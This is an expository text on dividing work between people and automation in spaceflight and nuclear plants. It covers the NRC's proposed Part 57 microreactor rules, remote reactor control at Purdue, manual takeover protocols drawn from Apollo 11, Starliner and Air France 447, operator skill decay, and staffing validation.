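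Each run followed a two-hour schedule of 12 activities, set on a quiet day during a return from an asteroid. In one activity, the crew refilled the water tank for the ship's plants, which were beginning to wilt. The crew or the ground team could operate some valves by computer, but others had a switch that only the crew could reach.

The researchers varied three things:

- the one-way delay, which was 1.2 or 5 seconds, 50 seconds, or 300 seconds;
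- the events, which were a normal day, several equipment failures, or a medical emergency;
- the tools, which were either close to those on the space station or a new set designed for long delays.

With the station-style tools, the crew and controllers spoke over voice loops, and the crew read procedures from static files. Controllers could follow the crew's progress only by asking. When something failed, people had to work out the cause from the alarms and choose a procedure themselves.

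The new tools moved some of that work to the spacecraft. Software made the first diagnosis and recommended a procedure, which the crew would otherwise rely on the ground to do. The crew could follow the procedure, see readings and send commands on the same display. A bar marked the current step, and controllers on Earth could see it too, after a delay. Crew and ground could also send text messages, which people can reread. Over a voice link, a crew member who misses a word has to wait a full round trip to hear it again, and may decide not to ask. In the morning, the crew got a longer period to prepare by themselves instead of a 15-minute live briefing with the ground.

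Workload generally rose with the delay for both the crew and the controllers. The new tools lowered workload for both groups and made coordination easier. With the station-style tools, crews rated their workload higher at the longest delay, 300 seconds, than at 50 seconds, but with the new tools their ratings fell or stayed flat. One possible reason is that a long delay interrupts a crew less if the crew has what it needs to carry on alone.

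The team had also predicted that crews would finish less of the schedule as the delay grew and more of it with the new tools, but its preliminary findings are about workload and coordination. A crew that feels less busy may not have finished more work or done it correctly, so these findings alone don't justify moving a task.

A bigger problem is that the crews and controllers used the station-style tools before the new ones, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also got the new tools all at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the diagnosis software or the text messages helped more. The longest one-way delay was 300 seconds, a quarter of the 20 minutes a Mars crew might face. A two-hour run has time for 12 round trips at 300 seconds, but only three at 20 minutes.

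Two earlier studies in 2009, a 105-day simulated Mars mission and an undersea mission, used longer delays of 20 minutes, but neither included an equipment failure. Frank and colleagues also cite a medical study in which an expert guided untrained people through an ultrasound scan. They still got good images with delays of up to 5 seconds, which is enough to cover a flight to the Moon. A doctor on Earth could therefore guide scans on a lunar mission, but on the way to Mars someone on board would have to learn that role.

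### Part 57

Nuclear power faces a similar problem with very small reactors, often called microreactors. Their developers want to put them in remote communities, at military bases and on industrial sites, where a full operating staff would be expensive and hard to recruit. On 1 May 2026 the NRC published proposed rules for them, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). The rules would allow both remote and autonomous operation, which the agency expects to be "a paradigm shift for the nuclear industry and the NRC".

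President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final Part 57 rule. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the NRC first finished a different rule, which lets applicants reuse data from reactors that the Departments of Energy and Defense have tested. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) describes two notices that the NRC published on the deadline day, but neither is the final Part 57 rule. Until that rule appears, the May proposal is the best guide to what the NRC intends.

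*Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, a set of NRC staff slides (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), gives two entry criteria, based on a reactor's potential for harm regardless of its power. A broad range of accidents must not expose anyone outside the site's restricted area to more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years, and the reactor may hold no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The design must also remove heat from a shut-down reactor by passive means.

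The proposal then sorts plants by whether they need operators to keep the radiation dose under 1 rem. If a plant does, each of its operators needs an individual NRC licence. If it doesn't, it is an "operator-independent facility" and can use generally licensed reactor operators, as some Part 53 plants can.

Part 57's test for using generally licensed operators is easier to pass than Part 53's, which also requires the designer to show that no credible human error could disable the features that keep the plant safe. Part 57 deals with human error separately, by requiring good human factors design wherever a credible operator or maintenance mistake could push the dose over the limit. A plant could therefore count as independent of its operators and still be vulnerable to a technician who reassembles something wrongly, a mistake that a distant operator would have difficulty noticing.

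### What the distant operator still has to do

Subpart P, the part of the proposal on operators, requires that the operator be able to perform certain duties from wherever they are. It has no equivalent of the older requirement for a licensed person "at the controls". Most of the duties match those in Part 53, and the table also shows how distance affects each one.

| Duty in the proposal | From a distant control room |
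|---|---|
| Start a shutdown immediately "from their location" | Works only while the connection does |
| Receive reactor data and evaluate an emergency | Limited to what sensors and cameras pick up |
| Promptly send out operations and maintenance staff | Depends on how far away those staff are |
| Notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities | Easy by phone, but harder if the reactors are in several states |
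| Approve a departure from the licence in an emergency | Possible, but the operator can't look at the equipment first |
| Directly supervise changes to the reactor's core | Someone with the right licence must be present, unless the plant refuels while running |

So the proposal doesn't remove people from sites altogether, but it does anticipate sites where nobody normally works. If such a site uses uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, the company must count its nuclear material at least every six months, instead of every year, to check that none is missing.

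The shutdown duty needs the most care. If the connection fails, the operator can neither see the reactor nor stop it, and so cannot shut it down immediately until the connection returns. An applicant could have the reactor shut itself down after a set time without contact. That would be safe, but a remote town that depends on the reactor for winter heat would also want to know how long the outage would last. Alternatively, the reactor could keep running alone, and the company should then state for how long and who would drive to the site. The NRC asked the public whether it should allow remote and autonomous operation at all, and what extra requirements it would need. A rule for lost connections should be one of the first requirements considered.

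In its discussion of drug and alcohol rules, the notice also warns that small groups at isolated sites can fall into groupthink and that their members may hesitate to report a colleague. It suggests adding video observation by people outside the group. Distance might help here, since an observer in another city doesn't have to work alongside the person they report.

### One operator, several reactors

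Subpart P does not limit how many reactors one person may oversee. It restricts a general licence to "the facility or facilities" where the operator works, so the wording already allows for more than one. Each plant's approved staffing plan would set the limit, as under Part 53, and changing it later would require a licence amendment.

There is a strong cost argument for sharing operators among reactors. Radiant, one of the developers, is designing a reactor that produces 1 megawatt of electricity, or 8,760 megawatt-hours a year at constant full power. At an invented price of $100 per megawatt-hour, it would earn $876,000 a year. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about six people. At an invented $150,000 each per year, they would cost $900,000, which is more than the reactor's revenue. If the same six people watched ten reactors, the cost would fall to $90,000 per reactor. Whether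 reactors this small get built may therefore depend on remote supervision.

Whether one person can do the job depends on how often two reactors need attention at once. Suppose each reactor needs a total of 30 minutes a day, at unpredictable times, which is 1/48 of the day. When one of ten reactors calls for the operator, the chance that at least one of the other nine needs help at the same moment is:

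1 − (47/48)⁹ = 0.17, or about one in six.

With 20 reactors, the odds are about one in three. A short wait should not endanger anyone at an operator-independent plant, so these odds might be acceptable.

This calculation assumes that problems at different reactors are unrelated. But NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, the agency's summary of the rule, promotes licensing many reactors of the same standard design, and identical reactors may run identical software. A faulty update, a storm or a network failure could make all ten need the operator's attention at once, which is more than one person can handle. Staffing plans should be based on that situation rather than an average day. They should also include a second person who can take over, because if a lone operator collapsed, every reactor would be unattended.

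### The test at Purdue

In 2026, researchers remotely and automatically changed the power of PUR-1, a small reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. It is used mainly for teaching and as a source of neutrons and gamma rays. According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), it was the first US reactor the NRC licensed to operate with fully digital instruments and controls, which made it well suited to the work.

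Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes the remote control of a reactor in Indiana. A Microsoft cloud system in Virginia connected the reactor to the laboratory's high-performance computers in Idaho. From Idaho Falls, the team calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod and sent the instructions. It began with an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand during the live adjustments. Patel (2026) also reported the Purdue work in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*.

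The reactor's own safety systems could stop the experiment and, according to the laboratory, "always have the final say". The laboratory's account doesn't mention anyone who could also stop it. But PUR-1 falls under the older Part 50 rules, so a licensed operator was presumably at the controls in Indiana and could have shut down the reactor.

The test showed that a remote system could correct small fluctuations and hold the reactor's power steady. This is useful evidence about the control software and the connection, but much weaker evidence about a remote operator's role, because nobody had to diagnose a fault from Idaho, send a technician to a site, or watch several reactors at once. Testing those jobs would require cutting the connection and staging a problem that the sensors only partly detect.

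In a Purdue University article, Stylianos Chatzidakis, associate director of the PUR-1 reactor, suggests that staff hundreds or thousands of miles away could monitor several reactors at once, and that PUR-1 could help measure the savings. The article also notes that remote operation would need communications that are secure against cyberattack. An attacker could target the connection to a distant control room without getting past guards, as an intruder in an ordinary control room must. Part 57 would require a cybersecurity programme scaled to the harm an attack could do.

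### The dispute over oversight

Supporters of Part 57 mostly point to its practical consequences. The Breakthrough Institute, a California research group that favours nuclear power, argues in *Part 57* that licensing rules written for large plants may add cost and delay to small, simple reactors without making them correspondingly safer. It also notes that the proposal builds on decades of experience with university and research reactors. In its comments, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that promotes new reactors, praised the NRC's staff for an ambitious draft with innovative approaches. When the NRC consulted on its rule about reusing test data, supporters including the reactor companies Valar Atomics and Deep Fission made a similar case, calling the traditional licensing routes slow and expensive, according to FedScoop.

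The NRC's own reasons are that it expects people to play a smaller part in preventing accidents at these plants and considers the older staffing numbers unsuitable for most of them. It estimates that Part 57 would save the industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on the discount rate. The estimate covers the whole rule, and the savings come from needing fewer exemptions, so they can't be attributed to remote operation. In POWER's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh describes regulatory uncertainty as a risk that drives investors away.

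Critics worry about who will check the companies' claims. The clearest public objections are to the data rule rather than Part 57. Opponents of the data rule included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York, and critics argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review each project itself and that safety standards would not change.

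The same worry applies even more to unstaffed reactors. Under Part 57, the NRC would send inspectors for particular checks instead of posting them at a plant full time. The agency is also losing staff. FedScoop reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were the most senior and experienced, and the White House's budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs. The Vanguard USA reports that in November the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members had examined NuScale's smaller crew. The NRC's cost estimate is based on 2,235 applicants under Part 57 over 40 years, an average of more than one a week.

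The low consequences of an accident are a good reason to require fewer operators, but they don't answer this objection. The consequences are low only if the plant's accident analysis is right, and the reviewers and inspectors are the people who would find any mistake in it. The Breakthrough Institute supports the idea but warns that the rule's assumptions about remote and autonomous operation could create "a new set of boundary problems".

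Supporters rightly cite the record of university reactors as good evidence that small reactors can operate safely near large numbers of people. But those reactors ran with a licensed operator at the controls, so we can't tell from their record how well the same reactors would perform with that operator a thousand miles away.

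## Taking over from software that fails

A licensed operator sits at the controls of an automated reactor largely so that someone can step in when the automation goes wrong. Engineers call this a manual takeover. A takeover protocol has to specify beforehand what triggers the takeover, who decides, how control passes, what the person must know before acting, and how control returns to the automation.

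Take the feedwater controller again. Suppose the water level sensor it relies on sticks at a reading that is too high. The controller closes the valve to bring the level down, although the real level was fine, and the steam generator starts to run dry. A protocol for this failure might look like the table below. (The numbers are invented.)

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The controlling sensor differs from both of the other level sensors by more than 5 points |
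| Who decides | The operator at the controls, without asking first |
| How control passes | The operator switches the controller to manual and says "feedwater B in manual, I have it"; the supervisor repeats it |
| What to know first | The level on the other two sensors, the valve's position, and the time left before the reactor shuts itself down |
| Way back | Technicians have repaired the sensor, the level is on target, the controller's demand matches the valve's actual position, and the supervisor agrees |

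The condition about matching the valve's position prevents a sudden jump when the operator switches back to automatic. Many controllers add up the error over time. Suppose this one demands 1 more point of valve opening for every minute that the level is 1 point below target. If the operator holds the level 2 points low for 10 minutes in manual, and the controller keeps adding up the error, its demand rises by 20 points. When the operator switches back to automatic, the valve jumps from 60 percent open to 80. Well-designed controllers avoid this by following the valve's real position during manual operation, but someone has to check that this one does.

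### Symptoms instead of diagnoses

A trigger is harder to write for a whole plant than for one valve. Before 1979, most American emergency procedures were event-based. Each covered one type of accident, such as a broken pipe or a steam generator tube rupture, so the crew had to identify the accident before it could choose a procedure. A crew that misidentified the accident would follow the wrong procedure. There was also no procedure for several failures at once, which is what happened at Three Mile Island.

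After the accident the NRC had plants rewrite these procedures around symptoms, meaning readings that anyone in the control room can see. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, the crew keeps checking six safety functions in order of priority:

1. The chain reaction has stopped.
2. Water is cooling the core.
3. The heat has somewhere to go, normally the steam generators.
4. Cold and pressure are not straining the reactor vessel.
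5. The containment building is intact.
6. The reactor holds the right amount of water.

Each function has a short chart of yes-or-no questions about readings, and each path through the chart ends in a colour. If a path ends in red, the crew stops its current procedure and switches to the one that restores that function.

Suppose a crew mistakes a tube rupture for a small pipe leak. Under the old system, the crew could follow the pipe procedure for an hour before anyone questioned the diagnosis. Under the new system, the second chart turns red if the core is short of water, whatever the crew has diagnosed. A wrong diagnosis still wastes some time, but the crew can keep the core cool without the right one.

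Someone still has to work out which generator is leaking in order to isolate it, so plants kept procedures for the most common accidents and run the six checks alongside them. For a 1994 NRC report, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis watched crews from two plants handle 38 simulated emergencies, chosen to be hard to interpret. As well as following the steps, the crews kept building their own explanation of what was happening. They needed this explanation, for example, to recognise when a procedure did not quite fit the situation.

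A clear trigger does not guarantee that anyone will act on it, either. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main feedwater. An operator tried to start the emergency supply by hand before the automatic system did, but pressed the wrong two buttons, which cut off that supply to both steam generators. The emergency pumps then shut down automatically. The procedure called for cooling the reactor by feed and bleed, but the shift supervisor held off because that would have spilled radioactive water into the containment building and the crew expected to restore feedwater soon. They did restore it in time. This is a reason to write down, next to the trigger, whether the person may wait.

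### When a designer may count on a person

A safety analysis may "credit" an operator action, which means that the plant's safety case depends on someone doing it. For credited actions, the American Nuclear Society has a more cautious method than comparing the time available with the time a crew is likely to need. Its standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, which dates from 1984, sets minimum times that a designer must allow before relying on a person. These include time for diagnosis, which is longer for rarer and more serious events, additional time for each control the operator has to work, and much more time for anything that requires leaving the control room.

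The tube rupture example shows the difference. The crew had 8 minutes and needed 7, so on paper it succeeded with a minute to spare. Now suppose the allowances are 10 minutes for diagnosis and 1 minute for each of two valves (invented figures, since the real ones depend on the type of event):

10 + 1 + 1 = 12 minutes, against 8 available.

The designer can't credit the action, even though most crews would probably manage it. Either software closes the valves or the designer changes the plant to allow more time. Germany took this idea further and designed its reactors so that no one had to act for the first 30 minutes of an accident.

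The NRC accepts the standard as one source of estimates among several, but its reviewers still want evidence that real crews can do the job in time. In a 1997 notice, the agency reminded plants that they may need its approval before replacing an automatic action with a manual one or changing the time assumed for a manual one. Manual actions are also proposed when digital protection systems replace older ones, because a software fault could disable every copy of the program at once. A company may offer a manual action as the backup, but it has to show that the operators would notice the failure using equipment the fault has not affected.

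NASA and Boeing applied a similar test to Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. The first test flight had no crew, so ground controllers replaced the astronauts as the backup to the software. Engineers accepted this only where a controller would have time to notice a problem and respond over the radio. In a few cases, such as a computer failing close to the station, controllers could not have responded in time, so engineers changed the software instead.

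### The alarm that did not stop the landing

People can keep control of a decision they would not have time to work out in the moment by working it out beforehand. The best-known example comes from Apollo 11.

A few weeks before Apollo 11, trainers put a computer alarm into a simulated Moon landing. Steve Bales, the guidance officer in mission control, called for an abort, which turned out to be unnecessary. *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call* recounts that Bales then asked his deputy, Jack Garman, for a "cheat sheet" of alarm codes and their meanings. According to Hack the Moon's *Jack Garman*, the flight director, Gene Kranz, told the team to write down every computer alarm that could occur. Garman wrote the list by hand and kept it under the plexiglass on his console. Kranz later recalled that the team also added a mission rule naming the alarms that would end a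 landing.

On 20 July 1969, about seven and a half minutes before landing, the lander's computer gave alarm 1202. The astronauts had never seen it in training, according to *Jack Garman, NASA Engineer Who 'Saved' Apollo 11 from Alarms, Dies*. Neil Armstrong asked for a reading on it. The alarm meant that the computer had more work than it could fit in. It restarted and dropped the less important jobs while continuing to steer the lander. Garman and Bales already knew that the landing could continue as long as the alarm was not continuous and the guidance data stayed good, and 1202 was not among the alarms that required an abort. Within about half a minute, mission control told the crew that they were "Go on that alarm". More alarms followed, including the closely related 1201, and mission control gave the same answer each time.

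Accounts differ on which alarm the team rehearsed. Monash Lens' *Koos control*, which credits the simulation to the trainer Richard Koos, reports that it was 1201 and that the team recognised 1202 as very similar. Other accounts give 1202. If the first version is right, the preparation was more impressive, because it covered an alarm nobody had rehearsed.

The written rules for the flight also made a hasty abort less likely. NASA's *Apollo 11 Final Flight Mission Rules* (1969) lists the failure, the phase of flight, the ruling, and notes on the cues for each specific rule. Wherever possible, controllers were to base an abort request on two independent indications of a failure. The crew would normally want two cues as well, and an alarm counted as one. The commander could still take any action he thought essential to the crew's safety, and he took over responsibility for the mission if communications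 failed.

The story comes mostly from the people it flatters, who told it many years later, and nobody tells similar stories about lists that went unused. The team was also lucky that the trainers happened to pick that kind of alarm. But the story shows how to respond to a bad rehearsal. The team had made the wrong decision because it lacked information that someone in the building could supply, so it put that information within reach of the person who would need it.

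### The wrong clock

Starliner's uncrewed test flight went wrong half an hour after launch on 20 December 2019. The fullest account of the takeover is by Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft*. All four are NASA flight directors, and two of them were directing the flight that day. They describe Boeing's mission operations team, which NASA staffed under a paid agreement. They have first-hand knowledge of what happened, but they are also judging their own team's work.

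Starliner's software runs the flight through three sequencers, programs that each work through a list of instructions, waiting for a trigger before every one. Two handle movement and pointing, and the third handles everything else. The software used time since lift-off to trigger only one event, the engine burn that puts the capsule into a lasting orbit. NASA's review in March 2020 found that the capsule had copied the time from the rocket too early in the countdown, before the rocket had set it correctly, so the capsule's clock was about 11 hours fast. By that clock, the time for the burn had long passed when the capsule separated from the rocket, and the burn did not happen.

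The controllers' contingency plan was to work out a burn themselves and send it up. They needed several commands to synchronize the sequencers, and interference kept cutting the radio link. The burn began before they had finished. The capsule was still holding its solar panels towards the sun instead of pointing its main engines the right way, so it fired many small thrusters at awkward angles and wasted propellant. Once it was high enough to be safe, the controllers stopped the burn. Starliner no longer had quite enough propellant to visit the station, and it landed two days later.

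After the clock error, each sequencer still did what its instructions required, given the clock time it had. Other parts of the software had cross-checks that would have caught a burn scheduled in the past, but this part did not. Dempsey and colleagues report that Boeing would add them before the next flight. NASA's review listed 61 corrective actions for this error and for a second software error, which engineers found and fixed during the flight. By the end of the reviews, NASA counted 80 recommendations.

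The team was able to take over only because it had practised. Controllers could leave the sequencers, do something by hand and return to automatic, but this took so many steps that they could do it only while the capsule was coasting. The clock error required them to do this during one of the busiest parts of the flight. A crew on board could have started the burn without the radio, but would still have had to notice that the clock was wrong.

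Simulations had already shown how a partial takeover can go wrong. In one, the controllers told the software to skip a step that would have failed. They understood the step itself but didn't realize that the commands after it depended on a trigger it contained, which made the software wait. Without the trigger, those commands ran immediately, and the capsule began configuring itself for re-entry too early. The controllers had to undo the changes by hand.

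This kind of training persuaded the team that mission control needed someone to watch the automation as a whole. They gave the job to the flight activities officer, who had built the crew's timeline on earlier missions. The officer follows the sequencers, works out when a failure elsewhere will leave them stuck waiting for a trigger, and warns the others. Most policies assign each person a piece of equipment to watch, but someone also needs to watch the software that coordinates all the equipment.

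### Flying by hand near the station

Starliner first carried astronauts on 5 June 2024, with Butch Wilmore as commander and Suni Williams as pilot. By design, the crew's only manual task on a normal flight is releasing the parachutes after landing. On this flight, they also spent part of the first day practising manual control. Boeing's *Starliner Manual Piloting Demonstrations Successful* (2024) describes them finding their orientation from the stars, as they would have to if all three flight computers failed, and speeding up and slowing down to show that they could break away from the station's orbit. According to SpaceNews, Wilmore reported that the manual control was precise, "much more so than the simulator".

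They needed it the next day, when five of the capsule's small steering thrusters went offline on the approach to the station. The software had switched them off because some of their readings were outside its limits. Thrust, for example, was lower than expected. Mission control called off the first docking attempt and, as NBC DFW reported, told the crew to wait outside the "keep-out sphere", a safety boundary around the station. Wilmore took manual control while Williams worked through test firings of the thrusters, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Boeing Starliner spacecraft docks at ISS with NASA astronauts after dramatic approach*. Four of the five came back, and the capsule docked 79 minutes late.

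Control changed hands more often than that summary suggests. In a 2025 interview with Ars Technica, Wilmore recalled that controllers asked him to take his hands off the controls so they could reset the thrusters, which was hard to do when he could barely steer the capsule. A thruster can't follow a pilot's commands and run a test at the same time, so a protocol has to state who holds control during each firing.

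At the time, officials played the problem down. Boeing's programme manager, Mark Nappi, said that the thrusters themselves had "worked great" and that the software's limits needed adjusting, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing’s Starliner CFT Docks with ISS Despite Thruster Issues* (2024). NASA's investigation, released in February 2026, found a much worse problem. The capsule could no longer move forward and "was no longer capable of docking" until some thrusters came back, as quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*. It also had weak control over turning in two of the three directions. NASA now classes the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

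The investigators nevertheless praised the decision to carry on and dock. Backing away to try again, or going straight home, could have made the thrusters worse and put the crew at greater risk. *We almost did have a really terrible day* (Wall, 2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the flight rules had been "appropriately challenged". The rules assumed that the capsule could leave safely, but leaving was the more dangerous choice. Apollo's controllers gained time by following a decision made in advance, while Starliner's had to recognise that theirs no longer applied. A protocol should therefore record the assumptions behind each rule, so that controllers can tell when it no longer makes sense.

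The investigation also showed that the software had not simply been oversensitive. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), the report recommends fixing faults in how propellant flowed through the thrusters and in a seal-like Teflon part inside them. Engineers had also let the thrusters run hotter than they were qualified for. Aerospace America reported that the root cause was still unknown that February, but the controllers had overridden a protection that detected a real problem. They badly needed the thrusters, and their method was defensible because they fired each one and checked the result before trusting it again. But they had justified the override with a theory about the software that later evidence contradicted.

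The crewed flight also shows the limit of manual control. A pilot can replace the software that chooses which thrusters to fire, but both use the same thrusters. The human-rating standard gives crews the right to override automation, but that right was much less useful after five thrusters failed. Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed flights. A policy that relies on manual control as a backup should list the equipment it shares with the automated system, because a fault in that equipment disables both.

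Deciding who was in charge got harder after the docking. NASA spent weeks arguing over whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them to avoid missing the one that mattered. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that declaring a mishap promptly would have made the lines of authority on that decision much clearer. The capsule came back empty in September 2024. One of its remaining thrusters failed during the return, and if one more had failed, a crew on board would have died.

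### What happens when automation fails on trained operators

Two spacecraft flights are too few to show how often people manage a takeover, but experiments can give a better idea. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, people did better at routine work and felt their workload was lighter, but when the automation failed, they did worse and had poorer situation awareness. These declines were clearest once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Some researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

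Most of that evidence comes from laboratory tasks that volunteers learn in an hour or so. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who works at the Norwegian institute that runs the Halden research simulators, tested whether it holds for professionals. They put licensed operators through realistic scenarios in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room and varied how much of the work the automation did. Their 2020 paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reports that more automation did not produce the predicted pattern of better performance in routine work and worse performance when the automation failed.

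Laboratory findings might not carry over to a plant's control room. Unlike a student watching one screen, a licensed operator has years of knowledge of the plant, hundreds of other readings to check the automation against, and colleagues in the room. But licensed operators are scarce, so studies like this are small and can easily miss a real effect. The result is a fair reason not to set a plant's level of automation from a laboratory curve. It shows only that the amount of automation did not make the difference that theory predicted, not that operators handle failures well.

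Skraaning and Jamieson later questioned what the experiments had been testing. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), they argued that researchers usually treat an automation failure as one device giving a wrong answer or stopping. Failures in real plants and aircraft are often more complicated. The automation may work as designed on bad data, several automatic systems may interfere with each other, or people may misunderstand what the system is set to do. Starliner's clock problem fits this description well, unlike a laboratory task in which a light comes on falsely.

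If they are right, a protocol with the trigger "the controller has failed" will miss many of the failures that matter, because nobody will be able to identify a failed controller. It is better to base the trigger on the result. For Starliner, it could have been "the engines have not started within 20 seconds of the planned time", measured on a clock in mission control. Staff could apply that trigger without knowing the cause, which is also the reasoning behind symptom-based procedures.

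### Losing the skill

A takeover also needs someone who can still do the work by hand. The best evidence comes from airline pilots, who have flown with heavy automation for decades. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without the map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

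Other work found more damage to handling skills. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two groups also differ in age and in the aircraft they fly, which may explain some of the gap. Judgement can decline too, and the loss can be quick. In a 2025 study in a Lancet journal, doctors in Poland who had got used to AI assistance in colonoscopy found precancerous growths at a rate of 22.4 percent when they worked without it, down from 28.4 percent before the AI arrived. The study compared two periods, so changes in patients or workload could account for part of the fall.

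No equally direct evidence exists for reactor operators. They have the advantage of regular training on simulators that reproduce their own control room, but the shifts they work to keep their licences may give them almost nothing to do by hand. If Casner's result carries over, operators would remember how to operate a valve but lose the habit of working out, without help, what the plant is doing.

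Scheduled manual operation is the obvious remedy. A crew could take the feedwater controller to manual for an hour each quarter while the plant runs. The cost is that people make mistakes the controller does not. In the 1980s, hand control of feedwater at low power was a leading cause of unplanned shutdowns at pressurised-water reactors. Suppose that 21 licensed people each do four sessions a year, that one session in 2,000 causes a shutdown, and that a shutdown takes a 1,000-megawatt plant off the grid for two days at $40 per megawatt-hour (all invented apart from the crew size, which comes from the earlier staffing estimate):

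- 21 × 4 = 84 sessions a year
- 84 ÷ 2,000 = 0.042 shutdowns a year
- 1,000 × 48 × $40 = $1.92 million per shutdown
- 0.042 × $1.92 million = about $81,000 a year

That is cheap for a large plant, though each shutdown also tests the safety systems unnecessarily. Practice on a spacecraft can do far more harm. In June 1997 the commander of the Russian station Mir, Vasily Tsibliyev, tried to dock an uncrewed cargo ship by remote control, to test the manual system as a cheaper alternative to the automatic one. Controllers had switched off the radar that would have shown the ship's distance and speed, and he had last trained for the task about four months earlier. The ship hit the station and punctured a module, which the crew had to seal off.

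Simulators avoid these risks, but they can teach the wrong feel. Wilmore's remark about Starliner is an example, although in that case the real capsule was easier to fly. Practice on the real machine is best kept to common tasks and to times when the machine is in a calm state and the automation is ready to take back control, because someone who is learning should not also be the last protection.

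Operators can maintain the mental skills for taking over more easily than the manual ones. Once a shift, one of them could predict what the automation will do next, such as which way a valve will move when power drops by 5 percent, and then watch. This takes a minute and adds no risk to the plant, and a wrong prediction reveals a gap in the operator's understanding before an emergency.

### Signs of a bad protocol

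The takeover on Air France flight 447 had most of the weaknesses a protocol can have. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two less senior pilots were at the controls. French investigators found that the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At one point the other pilot announced that he was taking control, but the first took it back almost at once without saying so. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither man could feel the other's inputs. The captain reached the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

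A missing trigger is the easiest fault to find in a written procedure. If a step says "take manual control if necessary", a reviewer can ask three operators at what reading they would do it. If they give three different answers, the step has no trigger. In the Air France case, the crew in effect had to take over whenever the software disengaged.

When people are confused over who has control, two of them may both be steering, as on the Air France flight, or each may believe the other is in control, as when two senior operators left the Hope Creek control room by different doors. Spoken handovers deal with both problems, provided that nobody acts until the other person has answered. When one of the parties is software, a display has to provide that confirmation. The panel should show which mode the controller is in and make a failed attempt to take control as obvious as a successful one.

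A protocol that calls the operator in too late is harder to spot, because it may look complete. In the earlier example of the failing feedwater pump, an alarm at 70 percent valve opening gave the operator time to spare. Suppose the controller instead alerts the operator only when the valve is fully open, and the water level then takes 2 minutes to fall far enough to shut the reactor down. Starting the standby pump takes 5 minutes, so the operator cannot prevent the shutdown, even without stopping to find out what is wrong.

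The automation should therefore call the operator when the correction it is applying passes a threshold set well below its limit. Some of these calls will be unnecessary, and operators who get too many will start to ignore them. A company can tune the threshold by counting how many calls at each setting led to any action.

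## Testing whether people can do the job the policy gives them

A role policy depends on a prediction, for example that a crew of a certain size will notice a failing pump, understand it and act in time. Companies can test this prediction first on paper, then by trying out parts of the design, then with full crews on a simulator, and finally by monitoring the plant in operation. The NRC's 2012 manual covers all four stages.

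### On paper

An operator can have enough time for each task but not for all of them together. The manual therefore has companies estimate the time, workload and number of people for each task, and record which tasks can overlap and which must wait for another to finish.

Suppose that one operator has 7 minutes of work in the first 8 minutes of an emergency. (The numbers are invented.) That is a load of 88 percent, which looks tight but possible. Breaking the time into two-minute blocks gives a different result:

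| Minutes | Work | Time needed | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Read the alarms; check that the reactor has shut down | 1.5 | 75% |
| 2 to 4 | Compare readings; start a pump; answer a call from the turbine hall | 3 | 150% |
| 4 to 6 | Confirm which equipment has failed | 1 | 50% |
| 6 to 8 | Close the valves | 1.5 | 75% |

The operator can't do 3 minutes of work between minutes 2 and 4. Either the phone call goes to a colleague or something slips.

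A desk analysis like this takes little effort, and it can rule out a crew that is too small before anyone builds a simulator. It is a much weaker reason to approve a crew, because it includes only the work the analyst thought of. The manual names several kinds of work that are easy to leave out, including paperwork, monitoring automatic systems, and noticing that one of them has failed. Even a full list of tasks won't include the two minutes a crew spends puzzled by a reading, or a phone call that nobody makes because two people each think the other has made it.

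### Trying out the parts

While the design can still change, designers can test parts of it with people. They might give six operators two versions of a feedwater display and time how long each operator takes to spot a drifting valve. Trials can also settle smaller choices, such as the manual's example of a mouse or a touch screen, where designers should compare how tiring each is and how long each takes to use.

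In trials, more automation is not always better. Hall (2023) tested computerised procedures with different amounts of automation, and the results only partly matched the predictions. Some of the benefits came from procedures that displayed plant indicators but had no built-in controls.

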